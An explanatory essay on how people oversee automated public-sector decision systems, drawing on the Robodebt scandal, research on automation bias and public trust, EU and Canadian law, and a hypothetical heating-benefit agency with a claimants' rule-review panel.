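Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes a policy official's email from that November calling the proposal "flawed" for the same reason. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 still said that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month said that no new legislation would be needed and didn't mention averaging.

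Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016. According to Macdonald, she said staff were being asked to "ignore evidence that no debt exists". The Canberra Times reports that when the head of the department told staff in January 2017 that its method of calculating debts had not changed, Taylor replied that she was being misled. In an anonymous account in Riotact (2023), another former employee says that managers threatened staff who wanted to take their objections further and told them to "shut up and just do our job".

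Taylor had access to the results and knew how to read them, but she had no power to stop the calculation. Her colleagues' experience suggests that objecting was also risky. A feedback form would not have solved this problem, because her managers already had her feedback.

Outside bodies did little better. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether the scheme was lawful. Senior officials gave him the 2014 advice with a false explanation of why it no longer applied, and he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report against critics. In 2018 a law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible, but the Department of Social Services never had it finalised. According to Lawyers Weekly, the Royal Commission found that sharing this draft should have led the other department to consult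 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, sooner.

Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The first case led the government to ask for the Solicitor-General's opinion, and he advised that averages alone could not prove a debt. In November 2019 the minister announced that the department would stop relying on averages alone. The government later agreed to repay $746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off $1.751 billion in debts.

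### Could checking each case have repaired the rule?

A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summarised the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". This is true if the human does the old kind of review. An officer who telephoned the woman in the example would have learned in minutes that she had been out of work for half the year, and would not have raised a debt.

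But the scheme did involve people. In a manual version that ran in 2015, staff did the work that the online system later took over. Like that system, they used annual tax data to raise a debt when someone didn't respond. Taylor was objecting to instructions that staff had to follow. Involving a person in each decision doesn't help if that person has to apply the unlawful rule.

Proper checks would also have made the scheme pointless for its designers. At 20,000 files a year, checking the original 866,857 cases would have taken about 43 years. The department could have hired more officers, but the predicted savings depended on not needing them.

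Appeals to the tribunal show the limits of case review even more clearly. Several tribunal members set debts aside because averaging income couldn't prove the money was owed. The department followed each ruling for the person who had appealed but kept averaging other recipients' incomes. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients couldn't learn that people with the same complaint had won.

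Yet two individual cases eventually ended the practice. The Federal Court could make a public declaration about the law, which the department could not treat as a correction to one file. Case review can therefore correct a rule if somebody has to act on the reasons for a decision as well as its result. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made several recommendations intended to link cases to rules in this way. It recommended publishing significant first-level decisions, bringing them to senior officials' attention, and making business rules available to independent experts. It also called for "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" when the agency designs programmes, and for managers to review and respond to staff feedback.

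Services Australia, the department's successor, says the government accepted all 56 recommendations, by its own count, at least in principle. The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of such failures. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) criticises a plan by Australia's disability insurance agency to calculate support packages with a program that staff can't override. According to the piece, even a tribunal could only order a new assessment, after which the program would decide again. If that is right, the new system would lack even the case-by-case correction that Robodebt's victims had.

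### Why people miss the errors they are there to catch

Taylor noticed the error, but many people in her position would not have. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. It causes errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a caseworker might never check an income figure because nothing flagged it. It also causes errors of commission, when a person follows the system's output despite contrary evidence, as when a caseworker confirms a refusal even though a payslip on her desk contradicts it.

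The legal and technology scholar Ben Green thinks that lawmakers have largely ignored this problem. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that evidence supports none of these approaches:

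- **Restricting solely automated decisions** is easy to evade, since an agency can have somebody approve each result without looking at it.
- **Discretion** often makes decisions worse. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges went the other way and often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention.
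- **Meaningful involvement** has no agreed definition. Its usual ingredients are the power to override, an understanding of the system and attention to other evidence. Overrides often go wrong, explanations can make people trust bad advice more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

Green also thinks the task is unreasonable. Agencies adopt a predictive model because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. This argument is weaker for written rules. The heating agency automated its rules because a program applies them quickly and consistently, not because it judges cases better than caseworkers do. Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, so it is more relevant to whether people can judge a risk score than to whether they can notice an incorrect income.

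The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reaches a similar conclusion and explicitly includes systems with predefined rules. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses a series of mistaken assumptions. Six of them have close parallels in the heating system:

| Mistaken assumption | EDPS's example | Possible case in the heating system |
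|---|---|---|
| **The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected** | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky | The tax office starts sending gross income |
| **It will pass unusual cases to a person** | A British symptom checker failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks | The program refuses the fire victim and alerts nobody |
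| **Its output doesn't affect people's judgement** | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when software suggested a wrong result | A caseworker who sees "refuse" looks for reasons to refuse |
| **A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it** | Police in Durham often followed a program's risk scores | A caseworker confirms 300 refusals a day |
| **The people involved have authority** | An advisory group couldn't change the algorithm that set British exam grades | Caseworkers need a manager's signature to overturn a refusal |
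| **People and machines do better together** | Pilots struggled to override an automatic control on the Boeing 737 MAX | Caseworker and programmer each assume that the other checks incomes |

These examples show that the assumptions can fail, but not how often they do. The Boeing case is also not a clear example of automation bias. The EDPS calls it overreliance, but also reports that the pilots distrusted the system and had too little information and training to override it, so the problem was more a lack of access and competence than too much trust.

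The exam case is the most relevant to a rules panel. In 2020 the regulator Ofqual used schools' past results to adjust grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. The outside experts Ofqual included could advise on the rule but had no power over it.

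### Blame for the nearest person

An overseer who lacks the power to prevent an error can still be blamed for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares her to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, while the nearest operator takes the blame.

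Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies that supplied the technology and the police chief both blamed the officers who used it. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen the system.

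Such blame is easier when the person's role is unclear. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied people's roles in consumer lending, starting from nine identified by Crootof and colleagues. A person may be there to correct errors, keep the process working when the system fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those affected, or take responsibility. The person may also stand in for human values, slow the process down, preserve a job, or help others deal with the system. Züger and colleagues add the role of handling special cases and argue that keeping the process working should be understood more broadly.

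A loan officer needs time and authority to correct errors, but can be made responsible for decisions just by being named on a form. A bank can therefore say its loan officers correct errors when they are only there to take responsibility. Züger and colleagues argue that people shouldn't have to accept liability unless they have the means to influence the result. They count anyone who significantly affects the quality of decisions, at any stage of a system's life, as a human in the loop, which would include people who revise its rules. They combined desk research, discussions and interviews with a model of the lending process. This method can show which roles exist, but not whether filling them leads to better loans.

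Robodebt is a partial exception to Elish's pattern, because formal blame eventually reached senior people. A later investigation found that two former department heads and ten other officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, SBS reports. One head's breaches included failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblowers' complaints, according to The New Daily (2024). The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of six officials and politicians referred to the Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department before the Cabinet decision, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The Commission referred neither for prosecution, because there wasn't enough admissible evidence.

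The official who misled the Ombudsman had herself raised concerns about averaging in January 2015, according to Macdonald. Even a senior official who knows that a rule is faulty may not keep saying so. Establishing who had known what took a royal commission that received more than 958,000 documents. An ordinary complaint about one refused claim will never get that much scrutiny, so the caseworker whose name is on the decision remains easy to blame.

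### Reviewing a system before people rely on it

Green would still involve people in decisions, but he proposes making institutions justify their systems before anyone has to oversee them. In the first stage, an agency would explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all. A decision that requires a lot of individual judgement is a poor candidate, and so is an algorithm that hasn't passed rigorous, open tests. If staff are supposed to oversee the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can, first in experiments with ordinary people and then with practitioners. After launch, it must keep monitoring what staff do. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification, and the agency can't use the system without approval. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

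Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, which is case review. His alternative, institutional review, is close to rule review, and a claimants' panel could take part in it. His criticism of human oversight therefore supports giving people a say over rules, although he offers no experiment showing that institutional review works better.

Robodebt gives reason for doubt. An elected Cabinet approved it, but officials had left income averaging out of the proposal. An independent Ombudsman examined it and provided the false sense of security that Green attributes to individual overseers. Publishing the justification would have helped, because anyone with irregular earnings could have spotted the flaw in dividing annual income by 26. But newspapers were full of reports of wrong debts by January 2017, and the scheme continued for almost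 three more years. The department paused it that month but later resumed it, so public reviewers need the power to keep a system switched off.

### What individual reviewers can still do

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, also offers evidence for human oversight, from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had caused the county's software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could judge the score alongside other information about the family. Green cites this study as an exception to the general pattern.

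This exception is important for rule-based systems because the faults in Allegheny and the heating example were similar. In both cases, bad data entered a system whose logic hadn't changed, and the staff had another source to check against. People in many of the forecasting experiments had no such source.

Judging reviewers by the number of errors can also undervalue their work. Suppose caseworkers overturn 100 refusals, 60 of them wrongly. Accuracy falls, because they have introduced 60 errors and corrected only 40. But the agency loses €3,600 a month on the mistakes, while 40 pensioners can heat their homes. Many people would accept that exchange. They can't use an error count to judge whether it is worthwhile, because the count gives both kinds of error the same weight.

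Reviewers are also the most likely to discover that a rule has failed. Taylor found the fault in Robodebt by working on files, years before the government accepted the legal argument. Her department ignored her warning, but it would not have received it at all if it had removed staff from the process completely. Green can reply that good oversight may still make an unjust system look acceptable, and he is right that oversight can't justify a system nobody should use. But most benefit rules are legitimate and only occasionally faulty, and for those it is worth having a caseworker who can see a payslip and has the authority to act on it.

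### What the law requires

European law covers case review and rule-based systems in two separate statutes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right applies whether the software learned from data or follows written rules, so it covers an automatic refusal of the heating supplement. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, state her view and contest the decision.

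An agency can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. Züger and colleagues discuss a European Court of Justice ruling on the German credit agency Schufa (case C-634/21), which held that a process can still count as solely automated if a human decision "draws strongly" on the system's output. The ruling partly closes the loophole that Green described a year earlier, though someone still has to prove how strongly the official relied on the score.

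In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. Anyone setting up a system should check whether the proposal has become law.

The EU's AI Act covers the conditions for oversight in more detail, but applies to fewer systems. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These articles cover access, competence and the power to intervene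 fairly well. They don't set a minimum time per case or protect an overseer who objects, although other laws may protect whistleblowers.

The EU classifies using AI to decide who gets essential public benefits as high-risk. The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

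Many rule-based systems will never be subject to these duties, because the recital excludes systems that run only on human-defined rules. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the distinction depends on whether a system infers its results. The guidelines exclude basic data processing that follows fixed instructions, but include systems that reason from encoded expert knowledge, such as early expert systems for medical diagnosis. The heating rule only compares three numbers with three limits, so it is probably outside the Act. A large program that combines thousands of rules through an inference engine, as XCON did, could be covered if its use is high-risk.

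The AI Act's distinction between AI and other systems doesn't match the risk to people. Robodebt subtracted, divided and compared numbers, and the lawyer IDM quotes says it was not technically an AI system. A European copy could therefore create hundreds of thousands of false debts without being covered by Article 14 of the Act, although the GDPR and ordinary administrative law would still apply.

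Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases its requirements on the effect of a decision instead of the technique used to make it. Its definition of an automated decision system explicitly includes rules-based systems, and covers those that assist officials as well as those that replace them. The heating rule would therefore count, however simple its logic. Federal departments must assess a system's likely impact, and their duties increase with it. In the 2021 version that Green quotes, a decision with a high or very high impact requires specific points of human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. But a final human decision is still case review, with all the weaknesses that Green describes.

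None of these provisions gives a claimant or caseworker the right to have a rule changed, so an agency that wants its panel to have that power must grant it, within the limits of the statute. The agency can fairly safely let the panel suspend the recovery of disputed debts, because it can still collect a real debt a few months later. The heating panel's terms could let it halt recoveries under a doubtful rule at once. They could also require the agency's lawyers to give a published answer within, say, thirty days, and bar recoveries from resuming until they do.

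## Telling affected people that humans are involved

Even a panel that can halt debt recoveries has only ten members. The other 49,990 claimants will learn about it from a line in a letter or on a website, if at all. Speaking up may affect the members' confidence, but the other claimants can only react to the news that somebody else takes part.

Researchers usually study such reactions with invented cases. In a vignette experiment, participants read a short description of a decision and rate it. The researchers randomly vary a detail, such as whether an official or a computer decides, and compare the average ratings. In a conjoint experiment, participants choose between two options with several features, each set at random. If people choose systems without human input 48% of the time and systems with a lot of it 52% of the time, then a lot of human input raises the chance that people choose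 a system by 4 percentage points, averaged over the other features.

Both methods are good at isolating causes, but they record opinions about systems that will never decide anything about the participants, who lose nothing by calling a procedure fair. A claimant who thinks a procedure is fair may drop an appeal she would have won, and these experiments can't show whether claimants would do this.

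### Visas and parking permits

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in the United Kingdom in December 2019. All of them compared systems for processing work visas. Half also compared systems for parking permits based on where a person lives, which leave officials little discretion, while the other half compared systems for permits based on need and caring responsibilities, which leave officials a lot.

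The researchers told participants that the algorithm was a set of rules for processing data automatically, so the results may apply to rule-based systems better than most research on attitudes to AI does. In every system, an administrator processed the application, while the algorithm made 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the decision. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change affected the chance that people chose a system.

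| Change in the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human share of the decision: none to 25%** | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| **None to 50%** | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| **None to 75%** | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| **Accuracy: 80% to 99%** | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| **Cost per application: £10 to £100** | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| **Appeal: possible to impossible** | −9 | −11 | −12 |
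| **Details of the algorithm: available to unavailable** | −3 | −5 | −3 |

In Horvath and colleagues' study, human involvement mattered little compared with accuracy and cost. Of the nine effects of human involvement, only the 4-point rise for visas is clearly significant, and they mark three others as marginal. They conclude that people wanted to cap human involvement at 25% when officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits. That conclusion rests on a difference of about three points between uncertain estimates, so it needs a second study.

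The comparison between accuracy and human involvement depends partly on the levels the researchers chose. Going from 80% to 99% accuracy cuts wrong decisions from 20 in 100 to one. But even a rise from 80% to 90% added 8 points for visas, twice as much as the largest human share did. The study may also understate the effect of human involvement, because even the fully algorithmic system had an administrator who processed the application, and participants may not have known what it means for a computer to make 75% of a decision.

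The option to appeal had a larger effect than any level of human involvement. This may be because a claimant can appeal when she needs to, while a fixed share of human input gives her no recourse if the official gets her case wrong.

Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make people more forgiving of systems that were inaccurate, expensive or didn't allow appeals. They found little evidence of this, so an agency shouldn't expect telling people that humans are involved to make up for a high error rate.

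### How much checking seems fair

Naomi Aoki's 2021 online experiment, announced in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, concerned the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop". In her title, Aoki stresses its importance for public trust. But the assurance is about decisions, so an agency could truthfully give it even if nobody had reviewed its rules for ten years.

The assurance is also vague about how much the humans do. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) tested four levels of human involvement with 1,598 online workers in the United States. Each participant read about only one level, applied to police searches, school admissions and refugee placement, and rated the fairness of each procedure from 1 to 7.

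Participants gave the highest average fairness rating, 5.20, when an official always did a separate analysis as well as using the computer's. An official working without a computer got 4.89, and one who usually relied on the computer and only sometimes did a separate analysis got 4.84, which was not significantly different. The computer alone, with no possibility of an override, got 4.64. All four were above the middle of the scale, so people didn't consider even the last procedure very unfair.

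The third result is a reason to worry that nominal oversight could falsely reassure people. An agency could let its program decide nearly everything, have officials check a few cases, and seem about as fair as an agency whose officials decide every case. The participants couldn't know whether the occasional checks found any errors.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked how accurate each procedure seemed. People thought that an official and a computer together would be the most accurate, and this belief accounted for much of that procedure's advantage in fairness. The low rating for the computer alone had a different source, because it remained after the researchers took perceived accuracy into account. People seem to expect double-checking to catch mistakes, and separately to dislike a decision that nobody can override. (Participants who liked a procedure may also have called it accurate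 for that reason, so the two ratings are hard to separate.)

People can be wrong to expect that humans will catch a system's mistakes. In several of the forecasting experiments, people who could change a model's forecasts made those forecasts less accurate. If claimants trust the heating agency because they assume its caseworkers catch errors, the agency should publish how many errors the caseworkers catch.

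### Giving reasons instead

People might care less about who made a decision if they knew why it went against them. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested this with 4,250 people in Germany, chosen to match the population in age, gender and education. Participants read official letters about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Some letters carried an official's signature, while others had no signature and stated that the decision was fully automated.

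The letters also gave one of four kinds of reason, or none. The examples come from the daycare letter, which told a mother her child would not get a place. The last two columns show how many points each kind of reason added to the 1-to-7 fairness rating across all three situations.

| Reason | Example | Gain, signed letter | Gain, automated letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference to regulations** | The authority allocates places under the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
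| **General criteria** | Allocation depends on the capacity of the centres she chose | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| **What would have changed the result** | She could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| **What caused the result** | The centres she chose have no free places | 0.82 | 1.22 |

People rated signed letters as fairer in every condition. The gap was at least 0.47 points when the letter gave no reason or cited regulations or general criteria, but only about 0.2 points when it gave either kind of individual reason. This smaller gap was not statistically significant for the refugee and the university applicant, but it was still clear in the daycare case.

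The same experiment allows a rough comparison between the effects of giving a reason and having a human decide. When neither letter gave a reason, people rated a signed refusal almost 0.6 points fairer than an automated one. Adding a specific cause to the automated letter raised its rating by about twice as much. By Henning and Langenbach's estimates, people would therefore rate an automated refusal that gives a specific cause about 0.6 points fairer than a signed refusal that gives no reason.

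That comparison involves an official who decides rather than one who oversees a computer. The nearest figure for oversight comes from Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, whose participants rated constant human checking 0.56 points above the computer alone. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the American participants judged a procedure before any decision, while the German participants read actual results. Still, an agency with limited money would do well to improve its letters before it spends money on telling people about its reviewers.

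A program with written rules can easily give such reasons, and they can make the system more trustworthy as well as more trusted. A man who reads that the agency refused him because he earns €1,560 can see at once that the figure is wrong. The reason is less useful to the pensioner whose house burned down. She does have too much in her account under the rule, and explaining the refusal doesn't change the rule.

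However, the results also show that a letter can easily win undeserved approval. The reference to regulations raised fairness ratings even though it gave readers almost no information. The letters about human decisions in this experiment differed from the others only in having a signature and no notice about automation. An agency could easily make both changes to every letter without improving its decisions.

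### People who depend on the decision

Most participants in these experiments weren't waiting for a visa or a daycare place. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and the United Kingdom that compared welfare recipients with other people. Participants could wait for an official's decision, for example for eight weeks, or get a faster one from an AI system with a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongly refusing a claim.

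Many people would accept slightly more errors for a shorter wait, but recipients were more reluctant. Non-recipients also overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients understood non-recipients better than non-recipients understood them. If the heating agency tests a new letter on its own staff or on a sample of the general public, it will probably overestimate how well claimants will receive it.

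Some participants learned they could appeal to a human administrator. According to the Max Planck Society, this raised trust only slightly. An appeal seemed to matter more in the permit study, where a system did 9 to 12 points worse without one. But people in that study had to choose between two systems that both used an algorithm, so an appeal could decide their choice even if they welcomed neither system. The welfare surveys let people say they preferred officials, and many in the United Kingdom did, even if the AI was equally fast and accurate.

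The survey researchers call for governments to include vulnerable groups when developing such systems. Their results are a good reason to ask recipients what they want. The surveys didn't test whether recipients would trust a system more after learning that other recipients had helped develop it.

### Which humans?

How much it reassures people to hear that humans are involved may also depend on what they think of those humans. For *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2026) interviewed 58 people in six parts of the United Kingdom about a planned system that would use phone data to predict relapses. Participants often wanted somebody to check the system's alerts, but how much they trusted the system depended on their relationship with their care team, and one said, "You have to be able to trust the person."

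Another participant, who had experienced compulsory treatment, feared that the system would give clinicians "ammunition". A third had dealt with two teams, and expected the system to be useful with the supportive one but to lead to hospital with the other. For some of these patients, the human in the loop was the main risk. Similarly, a claimant whom a caseworker once wrongly accused of hiding savings might feel safer dealing with a program than with a caseworker.

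Participants also wanted something close to maintenance, in which patients, relatives and clinicians would report wrong alerts so that the developers could adjust the algorithm. One participant would try the system only if their own view counted. Participants wanted to know the system's limits from the start and to hear quickly about any mistake. Eisner and colleagues asked about a system that didn't exist yet and that would learn from data. The interviews show what these people would ask for, but not how much their trust would rise if they got it.

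Telling people that the human reviewers are experts may not increase their trust further. Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Ties of Trust*, showed 29 people, mostly university students, a tool that used ChatGPT to analyse Greek political speeches. One group of 15 rated the accuracy of a first chart at 2.93 out of 5. They rated a second chart at 3.93 after learning that humans had validated it. When they heard that the validators were data journalists, the rating stayed at 3.93. In interviews, some participants doubted that journalists could be politically neutral.

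The human validation probably explains only part of the one-point increase. The other 14 participants believed at first that ChatGPT alone had produced both charts, and their rating still rose from 2.86 to 3.50. That leaves about 0.4 points for the validation, and the uncertainty ranges of the two groups overlap. Paraschou and colleagues write that human involvement significantly increases trust, but the result is at most a hint of this because the study had so few participants and asked about accuracy instead of trust. It also suggests that an impressive job title may not reassure people who suspect the profession of taking sides.

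### The missing comparison

None of the studies described here tested whether people trust a system more when they learn that humans maintain its rules. The researchers varied how much of each decision a human makes, how often an official checks a case, who signs the letter and whether a person can appeal. These all concern case review, so the results can't show how claimants would react to learning that a panel reviews the rules.

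Affected people might value the panel less than a caseworker who can help them this week, or resent not being on it. But people who care most about accuracy might value the panel more.

The heating agency could find out by testing four versions of the same refusal letter:

| | No panel mentioned | Panel mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| **No review mentioned** | The refusal only | "Ten claimants can change the rules we used." |
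| **Review mentioned** | "A caseworker can change this decision." | Both sentences |

Half the letters in each group should also give an individual reason, which would show whether either sentence adds anything once people know why the agency refused them. Another version could tell some readers that the agency adopted two of the panel's six proposals and others that it adopted none. If both records raised trust equally, people would be responding only to the panel's existence.

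The participants should be people who claim benefits, because other people predict claimants' views badly. The experiment would also have to be large. Henning and Langenbach had about 425 people in each group. Judging by the uncertainty in their estimates, an experiment with groups of that size would usually detect a difference of 0.25 points on the fairness scale but often miss one of 0.1.

### What an honest notice would include

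Until someone runs that experiment, an agency can at least avoid claiming more than is true. "Our decisions are subject to human oversight" could describe a caseworker who reads every file or a manager who glances at a monthly total. A notice about a refused heating claim could be much more specific. The figures in this one are invented:

> We refused your claim because our records show that you have €10,500 in savings. Your savings must be below €10,000. A computer program made this decision, and none of our staff looked at your claim. If a figure is wrong, or your situation is unusual, you can ask a caseworker to look at your claim. Last year 1,200 people did, and we changed the decision for 300 of them. Parliament sets the savings limit, and we decide what counts as savings. A panel of ten claimants can propose changes to that definition and block changes that we propose. Last year the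 panel proposed six changes. We adopted two and published our reasons for rejecting the others.

The notice names who can change a decision and, separately, who can change a rule. It also lists what the panel can't do, so that the claimant doesn't waste time asking it to raise a limit that only parliament can change. If a charity or the agency chose the panel's members, the notice should include that too, since people's trust may depend on who the members are.

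The numbers matter because readers can't tell from a panel's description whether it has any effect. A panel that has changed nothing in five years would have to report zero changes. But a high number isn't always good, since an agency that amends its rules every month may have started with bad ones. So the agency should also publish, perhaps on its website, what each change was meant to fix and whether it worked.

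All this makes the letter longer, which could make it seem less fair. Henning and Langenbach suspect that the long list of criteria in their university letter may have lowered its fairness rating. The agency could put the reason and how to get a review first, and move the panel's record to the end or to a separate page.

Candour may also reduce trust in the agency. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read about tax, welfare and bail decisions. A description of AI that stressed its benefits raised trust in government by half a point compared with a description of human officials, but people felt less in control. When the description also said the system was opaque, hard to challenge or hard to give up, trust fell below the level for human officials, and about two-thirds or more of readers wanted less AI.

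Wuttke and colleagues told their readers about a problem but didn't offer a remedy. The heating notice tells claimants that nobody looked at their claim and how to request a review by a person, so the loss of trust might be smaller. Some claimants would still trust the agency less after learning that a quarter of reviewed refusals were wrong. If that leads more of them to check their own figures and ask for a review, the agency will have more work, and some pensioners will get the €60 a month they were already owed.

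## Measuring whether participation earned trust

A candid notice can lower claimants' trust in the heating agency and still leave them better off, so the agency can't judge its panel by a trust survey alone. It also needs to know what people do with the system's results and how often those results are right.

### Trust scales

The questionnaire researchers use most often is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable", and five are negative, such as "I am wary of the system".

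Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so many researchers reverse the negative answers and average all twelve. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this assumption with 1,485 people who watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car performing well or badly. A single score fitted the answers poorly. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, whereas exact opposites would give −1, and the researchers recommend scoring them separately. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found that the answers formed separate trust and distrust clusters, but they still consider the overall average usable. Both teams acknowledge that the clusters may come from the positive and negative wording. Separate scores are safer because they can distinguish a claimant who suspects the agency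 from one who has no opinion yet.

The positive statement "I am familiar with the system" is a problem for any study of participation. A panel member who has spent a year reading the rules could move from 2 to 6 on this statement without trusting them any more. That alone would raise her average on the seven positive statements by almost 0.6 points.

McGrath and colleagues offer a short version that avoids this problem. Its statements cover only whether people are confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it, and its length makes it practical for repeated surveys. It has no statement about integrity, but people still gave lower scores to a shopping assistant that secretly favoured sponsors. However, the participants only read about the systems and said what they would do, so the scores predict intentions but may not predict behaviour.

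An agency that writes its own question may end up with a leading one, such as "Do you trust our rules more now that claimants help to review them?" Scharowski and colleagues also warn that home-made scales and single questions have usually had little testing and make studies hard to compare.

### Reliance and override rates

People's behaviour can follow a system's performance even when their stated trust doesn't. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 online participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. They then saw a program's answer and could change their own. Over 300 images, the program's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the others.

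Participants rated their trust in the program every ten images, and the researchers detected no change in either group. But people tended to switch to the program's answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The evidence for this is modest because the two trends differed significantly from each other, but neither was significant on its own. Holland and colleagues suspect people lacked feedback on how well they were doing. The agency should make sure caseworkers have heard about the results of a repair before concluding that it had no effect on trust.

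The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which people switch to the system's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also describes the weight of advice, which is how far people move a numerical estimate towards the advice. Both measures are more informative than a count of agreements, because a caseworker who agrees with the program may have reached the same answer without it. However, neither measure shows whether people were right to follow the system.

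The override rate has the same limitation, because a high rate alone doesn't show that doctors were careless. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 hospital studies, found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

The rate also depends on what counts as a response. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* counts a response only if the alert leads to an action such as placing an order, while the Colorado heart-failure trial counted almost anything except an outright dismissal. One theory in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* attributes alert fatigue to workload, so workload may affect the rate too. If the agency hires more caseworkers in the month its panel starts, overrides might fall for that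 reason alone.

### Estimated accuracy

Another approach is to ask people how often the system is right. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes scales on which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet certain criteria. The agency can compare these estimates with the true figure, which it can't do with a rating of 5 out of 7.

A question about a rule's accuracy has to specify the measure. Suppose 200 claims contain a wrong income figure, and a rule flags 190 of them along with 210 with correct figures. The rule finds 95% of the wrong figures, but only 47.5% of its flags are warranted, so a caseworker asked how accurate it is could correctly answer either "95%" or "about half."

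Averages can also hide errors. Suppose 47.5% of flags are warranted. If half the staff think none are and the other half think 95% are, their average estimate is correct even though every one of them is wrong. People may also misjudge changes in accuracy. Participants in Honeycutt and colleagues' study thought a detector was getting worse when its accuracy was constant.

The agency could tell people the true figure, but this may not improve their decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which showing a model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but wasn't enough to improve joint decisions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) notes that attempts to calibrate trust don't always succeed. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) proposes an indicator of whose opinion to trust in each case. The evaluation used data from earlier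 studies, so it can't show whether people would follow the indicator.

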